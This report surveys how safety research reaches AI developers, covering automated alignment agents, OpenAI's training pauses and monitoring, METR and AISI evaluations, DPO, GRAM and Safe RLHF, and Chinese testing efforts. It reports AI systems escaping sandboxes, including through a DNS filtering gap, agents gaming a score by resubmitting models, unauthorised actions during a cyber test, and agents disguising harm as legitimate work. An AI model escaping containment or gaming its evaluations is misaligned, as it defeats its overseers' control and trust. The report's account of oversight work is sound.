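Anthropic also uses its own models to do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten problems in small open-weight models. The problems included deception, reward hacking, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

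Five agents worked on each problem at once, for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and got a score. It then tried again, with the other agents' results to learn from. The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

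If a model behaved well in 40 percent of tests before training and 70 percent after, the method had closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and a method that made no progress on any one of them scored zero overall. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

For all ten problems, the best method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

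For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour.

However, the contest favoured the agents, because the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A fairer reading is that agents can now test many plausible fixes very cheaply once someone has built a good test.

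A well-funded university could have done much the same work up to this point, because the small models are public and Anthropic released the code. The last experiment needed an insider because it used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for it. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit covering the ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples.

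Getting most of the way from a finding to a working method now takes days, at least for problems like these. But the experiment doesn't show that Anthropic used the result in a released model, and the audit covered only the problems the agent was trying to fix.

A monitor caught the agents cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues worry more about unintentional mistakes. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, so agents could produce a convincing safety argument with an error that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Chen and colleagues accept this point and limit their claims to problems that researchers can already measure.

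### OpenAI stops its own training

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's leaders used their authority to decide twice in 2026 to stop training.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the first pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In early August, OpenAI also concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward,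 for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold.

OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI said the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

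Part of this monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, which is what Google's accidental penalty made less reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

The August measures did not prevent an internal research model from escaping a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model got out through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

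During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those used in aviation and nuclear power.

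Before training resumed, OpenAI rebuilt the environments to work offline and set its strongest models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. This in-house research had an unusually short route into practice because the people who needed the results were running the test.

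By November, OpenAI had added formal checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. A central system can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop its own most valuable work, which no university or nonprofit could have made OpenAI do. They are weaker evidence that research findings can lead a developer to stop, because the first pause came after a break-in at an outside company and the second came after another escape.

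### When the in-house route fails

The best-known failure is OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Fortune reported at the time that the team had never received close to its promised share.

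OpenAI replied that it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to integrate the work more closely. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Spreading the researchers out may make their work easier to adopt, but it leaves no separate budget that outsiders can hold the company to.

The expertise wasn't lost to the field. Leike joined Anthropic the same month and is an author of both papers on constitutional classifiers.

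Companies can also keep findings to themselves. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, and a former employee said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. Some secrecy is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. Google chose to publish its accident with Argon, but nobody knows how many similar accidents go unpublished.

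A company can also rewrite its commitments. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised to pause training if the company's safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. It added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change to Time magazine, arguing that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

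Kaplan may be right about the effect of stopping alone. Still, the old promise mattered only when it would be hard to keep, and Anthropic removed it as that situation came closer. In November 2026 Cheng also pointed out that the new roadmap had no goal for alignment. The roadmap covers only some of the company's priorities, and Anthropic clearly does a lot of alignment research, so the missing goal is better evidence of what outsiders can hold the company to than of what it works on.

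OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. It can relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

Some revision is sensible, because the companies wrote their first policies before they knew which dangers would appear first. METR lists plans for updating the policy among the elements these documents share. Revisions can also make a policy stricter, as when OpenAI extended its safeguards further into training.

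Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025) in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google had not rewritten these commitments. It said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model, and it published a report some weeks after the launch.

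Commercial pressure is behind several of these failures. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, though agreement would be hard to reach. OpenAI's monitoring and its products share computing power, which was so scarce that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

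OpenAI says it has accepted what its August announcement calls "great cost and delays to frontier research." The announcement also says that safety and alignment work would move to the newly secured systems first. When the research model escaped nine days after Siddiqui's report, OpenAI stopped its own training without waiting for its rivals to agree.

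## How outside research reaches Western companies

Outside researchers can test a company's models and report what they find, or invent a method that the company's engineers want to use. They can't retrain Claude or hold back a new version of ChatGPT. The company decides how much access to give them and, in most cases, what to do about the results.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with probably the deepest access any nonprofit has had to a frontier developer. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready.

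The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the team amounted to two and a half full-time people, so the work took about half a year of one person's time. The team held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data.

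Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight, which seems right, since someone who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for training runs to finish.

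This conclusion would have been hard to reach from public data. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models' scores fit a single jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and no other change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation much less plausible.

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Readers of the public version would have imagined a figure further below two, and METR suggested that "roughly two"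 would have been more informative.

The gap mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for research acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

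On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR's review may have hastened the announcement, but a company about to sell shares also has other reasons to be careful about what it tells the public.

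Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

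### Who sets the terms

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat METR's assessment of research acceleration, because the data are secret.

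Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

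OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for information from conversations is stricter. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

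Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, has the most direct route into practice. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who are supposed to use its findings to make training safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Working closely with a company's engineers probably makes an outsider's findings more useful to them, but it also makes the research less like an independent check.

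Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

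Evaluators also have financial ties to the companies, though weaker ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators not to hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the acceleration study, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, meaning free use of its models. According to its website, METR uses access and tokens from several developers for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Losing a company's goodwill would therefore make some of this work harder.

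METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic in public more than once. In its May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey that Anthropic cited was poor evidence of overall risk. This is evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time and METR can't make the company act on its findings.

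### Tests by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its hardest test of hacking ability so far on 1 December 2026. The test, called Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. Earlier networks of this kind had a weak point for the model to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI spent five months building the network with SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

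| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

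OpenAI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which few outsiders could get a company to do. The results therefore show what the models can do without the refusals and monitoring that ordinary customers would face. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts and further restricts the riskier ones.

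AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires the strictest safeguards at this level, so a company might be tempted to avoid the rating. But OpenAI had already given it to GPT-6.2 Astra at launch, about two weeks before AISI published its results. The results didn't force OpenAI to do anything new, but they make it harder for the company to lower the rating later.

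AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days, from 10 to 13 November. That can be long enough to show that a model can break into a network, since a few successes are proof, but not to rule it out. It is also too short to show that the model's safeguards will hold, because criminals can keep trying for months after the launch.

An earlier AISI test had a larger, though unintended, effect on a developer. During this cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of its unreleased models for several weeks after this and one other incident. This is the clearest case of an outside test leading a Western developer to stop something expensive, but the model's misbehaviour during the test prompted the pause, and a bad score might not have been enough to do so.

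CAISI's access also began voluntarily, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to let it test major new models before and after release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and the company used them to improve its filters.

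Companies act fastest on security flaws like these because they are easy to confirm and fix, and embarrassing to leave alone. The company doesn't have to delay a launch or agree with an outsider about how to interpret uncertain evidence, as Anthropic would have had to do with METR.

### Rivals as outside testers

Frontier developers can also test each other's models, and they have expertise and computing power that most nonprofits lack. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's publicly available models. Anthropic looked for sycophancy, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and abilities that could undermine safety tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic found that two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did about as well as its own models, but it was more worried about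 misuse of the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

In 2026 the two companies nearly stress-tested each other's models again, but the plan didn't go ahead. Such testing depends on both companies wanting it at the same time. Each has to let its main competitor look for embarrassing faults, and a competitor isn't a neutral judge of them.

### A training method from Stanford

A university can avoid the problem of access by inventing something useful and publishing it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is probably the best example. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published it in May 2023 as a simpler way to train models on human preferences.

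The usual method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, had two stages. First, the developer used people's comparisons of answers to train a separate "reward model" that predicted which answer they would prefer. Then the developer used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. The second stage was expensive and often unstable.

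The Stanford group showed that the reward model was unnecessary. For the best possible chatbot under that method, the reward for an answer can be worked out from how much more likely the chatbot is to give that answer than the original was:

reward = β × log(new probability / original probability) + a term that depends only on the question

The number β sets how strongly the training discourages drift. When two answers respond to the same question, the last term is the same for both and cancels out. The developer can therefore train the chatbot directly on each pair by minimising

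loss = −log σ(β × [log(new P / original P) for the preferred answer − log(new P / original P) for the rejected answer])

Here P is the probability that the chatbot gives the answer, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training the new and original probabilities are equal, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the chatbot then becomes twice as likely to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one, and β is 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.626. Training continues to lower the loss over many thousands of pairs.

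Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. They did not need access to any unreleased model, but one experiment relied on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers that Anthropic had released the year before.

Companies quickly adopted DPO. The French developer Mistral used it for a chatbot in December 2023. In July 2024, Meta reported that it had used DPO for Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta had found that DPO worked better than a standard reinforcement learning method and needed less computing power, though its engineers had to change the loss function to keep training stable. Meta also used DPO for safety training by including attempts to get harmful answers, and harmless questions that resembled them, among the preference pairs.

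In December 2024, OpenAI began offering DPO to customers who wanted to adjust its models. This shows that its engineers knew the method well, but we don't know whether OpenAI uses it to train ChatGPT. We know much more about Meta because it published a long technical paper with its open-weight model.

DPO had an advantage over most safety research because it made training cheaper and the product better. But it trains a model toward whatever the preference data reward, so a developer can use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to flatter its users. The number of companies that adopted DPO is therefore weak evidence of how much safer their models became.

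### Knowledge that a developer can remove

AE Studio, a software company with a safety research team, worked with Anthropic to develop a more recent method aimed at misuse, called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which is meant to confine hazardous knowledge to parts of a model that the developer can delete. No company has put GRAM into a product.

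A developer can already filter dangerous texts out of the training data, but then nobody gets the knowledge, not even a vaccine laboratory with a good reason to want it, unless the developer trains a second model. GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model is trained on ordinary text, it learns roughly as usual. When it is trained on virology, it can use everything it has learned to predict the next word, but most or all of the resulting changes go into the virology neurons. After training, the developer can keep that group for the vaccine laboratory and delete it for everyone else.

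In the first experiment, a tiny model was trained on children's stories covering 48 topics, with removable neurons for four of them. After the neurons for a topic were deleted, the model predicted stories on that topic almost exactly as well as a model that had never been trained on any. The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deletion again worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, with little loss of general ability.

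The team then tried to restore the deleted knowledge by training the model on malicious data. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. An unlearning method applied to a finished model did much worse, and most of the deleted knowledge came back. Resistance to this kind of retraining is particularly relevant to open-weight models. AE Studio says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the research in July 2026 as a promising way to make such models safer.

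One training run with four removable groups gives sixteen possible versions of the model, because each group can be on or off. Filtering would need sixteen runs to produce them. But a simpler alternative called LoRA, which trains small add-ons for a filtered model, did about as well as GRAM in the main tests. GRAM did better than LoRA when several subjects were switched on together and when half the training data had no labels. In the test with missing labels, it also beat filtering. That advantage may matter more in practice, because no company could accurately label all its training data.

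The team tested models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, and the relative effect of deletion grew with size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. The tests also measured how well a model predicted text about virology, not whether it could help someone make a virus. The team hasn't worked out how to turn a GRAM model into a chatbot that follows instructions.

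AE Studio had help from Anthropic that a university group working alone would lack. Two of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, and the company contributed computing power. One of the two, Alex Cloud, was the lead author of the 2024 paper on gradient routing, the technique that GRAM extends. So some of the people who would have to argue for the method inside Anthropic already understand it.

Even so, Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Anthropic can add a filter like the constitutional classifiers to a finished model and remove it if customers complain. But GRAM has to be built in from the start of pretraining, so Anthropic would have to risk an entire frontier training run on a method nobody has tested at that scale.

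## How Chinese university and state laboratory research reaches companies

Chinese research groups can try to change how companies handle their models by publishing methods or data, testing the models, or helping write standards that regulators may later enforce. Researchers have done serious work in all three ways, but frontier models that changed as a result are much harder to find, partly because Chinese developers publish so little about their safety practices.

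### A training method from Peking University

In October 2023, five months after the Stanford group published DPO, Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University published Safe RLHF. The Stanford group wanted to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Yang's group wanted to change how it deals with harm.

In the usual method, people pick the better of two answers, and "better" mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. If a user asks how to pick a lock, one person may choose the detailed answer and another the refusal, and the reward model has to learn from both. The Peking group asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments. People also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, so the cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones.

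Training then looks for the chatbot with the highest average reward that keeps its average cost within a limit, b:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ b

To solve this problem, the researchers used a Lagrangian, a standard mathematical tool that turns the limit into a price:

L = average reward − λ × (average cost − b)

The number λ, which can't be negative, is the weight given to harm. Training adjusts the chatbot to increase L. It also raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers λ when it is below.

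Suppose the limit is zero and a user asks about mixing cleaning products. The last three columns show each answer's reward minus λ times its cost.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a toxic gas | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Which products to keep apart, and first aid | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| A flat refusal | 0.5 | −3 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.5 |

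When λ, the weight on harm, is 0, the chatbot scores highest by giving the instructions. It scores highest by giving safety advice when λ is 0.5, and by refusing when λ is 2. A developer who fixes λ in advance has to guess a good value, but Safe RLHF adjusts it during training. If the chatbot always gave the instructions, its average cost would be 2, so λ would rise. If it always refused, its average cost would be −3, so λ would fall until refusing no longer scored highest.

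The group applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from Stanford, in three rounds. The share of harmful answers to the group's test questions fell from 53 percent to about 2.5 percent, and human raters found the final model more helpful than the original.

However, the limit applies only to the average harm score, which makes it a weak safeguard against severe risks. If nine answers score −1 and a tenth, which helps with a weapon, scores 8, the average is −0.1 and the chatbot passes. The group also tested mostly everyday harms, such as violence, hate speech and breaches of privacy, on a model too weak to help a weapon maker much.

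### Who used it

The best evidence of a link to a company is that at least five of the eight people who wrote the Safe RLHF paper also helped write the technical report on Baichuan 2, an open-weight model that the Beijing start-up Baichuan released in September 2023. The report describes safety training with a reward model that combines helpfulness and harmlessness, but it doesn't mention Safe RLHF's separate limit on harmfulness. Baichuan therefore had the researchers' help but may not have used their method. The company later turned to medical AI and isn't among today's leading developers.

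The group's data spread more widely. BeaverTails, a set of more than 330,000 questions and answers with safety labels, and a second dataset from the Safe RLHF project have become common tests for safety filters. In 2025 Alibaba used both to evaluate Qwen3Guard, a model that flags harmful prompts and answers. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, and IBM had tested their own filters on both datasets in 2024. Developers have thus adopted the data for testing, which can reveal a filter's failures but does not fix them. The licence forbids commercial use of the data, which probably discourages companies from training products on it.

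Developers whose models have similar features didn't necessarily borrow them from Peking University. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2, which it released three months before the Safe RLHF paper appeared. DeepSeek's published account of R1 also describes a separate safety reward model, trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, but doesn't describe a limit on harm scores or an adjustable penalty for harm.

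No frontier developer appears to have reported using Peking University's full Safe RLHF method on a released model. One likely reason is that it is expensive. It keeps six models in memory during training, compared with four for the usual method and two for Stanford's DPO, and it needs people to judge each pair of answers twice. DPO lowered the cost of something engineers were already doing, whereas a company that adopted Safe RLHF would pay more for a benefit its customers might not notice.

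In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published SafeWork-R1, which it made by retraining a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. It could do this because Alibaba had published the model's weights. The laboratory reported an average improvement of about 46 percent on safety tests with no loss of general ability. People who use Alibaba's own version got no benefit, and there is no public sign that Alibaba adopted the training method.

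The laboratory's AgentDoG would be easier for a company to adopt. It is a set of small models that monitor an AI agent, flag unsafe actions, and identify the source of the risk and the damage it could cause. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the laboratory released the models openly in three sizes, along with a test of 500 agent interactions that people had checked. A developer could run AgentDoG alongside an existing agent without retraining the agent, as Anthropic runs its classifiers alongside Claude. Again, no large developer appears to have said it does this.

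### Tests by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It is much like a Western developer's safety framework, but they presented it for use by any developer. For each severe risk, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at an unacceptable level. A model below both lines can be released routinely. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and if a model passes the red line, the developer must suspend its development or release.

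The partners then tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for AI research outside human control. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. For most models, the testers couldn't rule out that they had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

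AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls this a significant step for China but describes Chinese testing as far less mature than British and American work. The laboratory used Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, so the British institute's work changed how a Chinese laboratory tests models. There is no comparable evidence that the laboratory has influenced Chinese companies, and no public evidence that Alibaba or DeepSeek uses the Shanghai thresholds to decide on a release. The laboratory can apply the thresholds to its own Intern models, but in that case it is acting as a developer.

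Concordia AI now runs similar tests regularly through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold and that its risk scores had risen severalfold. Developers may have improved their misuse safeguards in response to outside tests, but they also have to meet content rules and can copy Western methods. The lack of progress on loss of control suggests that research does not strongly influence developers, since Chinese academics have published a good deal on deception and self-replication.

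Dai Jiarun of Fudan University co-founded the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, which is building infrastructure for third-party evaluations, according to South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China’s AI labs reveals about the battle for global soft power* (2026). In 2026 the lab tested five open-weight models. Testers of open weights don't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't redact their findings, as Anthropic did with METR's. But they usually can't start until release day, so their results may influence the next model but not the copies people have already downloaded. No developer appears to have said that the Nuwa tests led it to change a model.

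Another Fudan team, around the computer scientist Yang Min, has built AutoControl Arena, a tool that developers could use before release to create test environments for AI agents automatically. Testers usually have to choose between environments that people build slowly by hand and ones that a language model makes up as it goes along, which may contradict themselves. In AutoControl Arena, the files, databases and tools are real code, so a file the agent deletes stays deleted for the rest of the test. A language model writes the parts that can vary, such as messages from colleagues. AI Safety in China reports that weaker agents in these tests caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate work.

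### What anonymous results do to pressure on companies

The state think tank CAICT has closer ties to developers than any university, because it works with the AI Industry Alliance, which many developers have joined. In July 2025 it published safety grades for 15 models that write code: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. Most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

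CAICT named the three companies but did not identify the models behind most of the results. Only four models did better than medium risk, so even if all four were Qwen models, at least five of Alibaba's nine had medium or high risk. We can't draw a similar conclusion about the other two companies. Zhipu's four models, for example, could be the best four or could include the two worst. The report therefore doesn't help a bank choose between GLM and DeepSeek for its programmers, and it gives a journalist no basis for asking either company why it failed.

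Naming the models would have drawbacks too. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that expect a bad grade might stop registering. CAICT can also tell a company privately what went wrong, so the company can fix it without embarrassment, as OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI reported. But OpenAI then described its fixes publicly, whereas outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba had any high-risk models or repaired them after July 2025. Anonymous grades therefore remove most of the outside pressure, leaving companies to improve only because they want to or because of what CAICT tells them privately.

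CAICT's 2026 assessments offer certificates and public results, which could give companies more reason to do well, though companies tend to advertise only the certificates they earn. The tests are also getting closer to frontier safety. Concordia AI reports that version 2.0 of CAICT's benchmark, from February 2026, added deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. The first test categories CAICT announced for the year covered only some of these topics, and its early results were for agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks.

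Some Chinese researchers name the model they tested. In a joint test, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found sensitive material in 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes. A Peking University group found that R1 could get stuck in endless reasoning when a user typed a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree, or random characters. This flaw is easy to reproduce and wastes expensive computing power, so DeepSeek had good reason to fix it regardless of its view of safety research.

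The most complete example concerns an AI agent rather than a frontier model. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent that operates a user's computer and accounts, spread quickly in China, and several government bodies warned of its security risks. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University published a weakness in the software along with a patch, which they could write because the code was public. Outsiders who find a weakness in a large language model can fix it only in their own copy.

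### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

China launched CnAISDA, its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, in February 2025 at the Paris AI summit. It represents China abroad and advises the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it wasn't set up to test frontier models itself. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. By bringing them together, the government avoided choosing one of several rival institutions to lead. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that the network had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

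The network therefore can't do what the UK institute did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its members can test models under their own names, as Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT did before it existed. The network may still help researchers be heard. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues expect the network's real effect to come from the extra political standing it gives such people.

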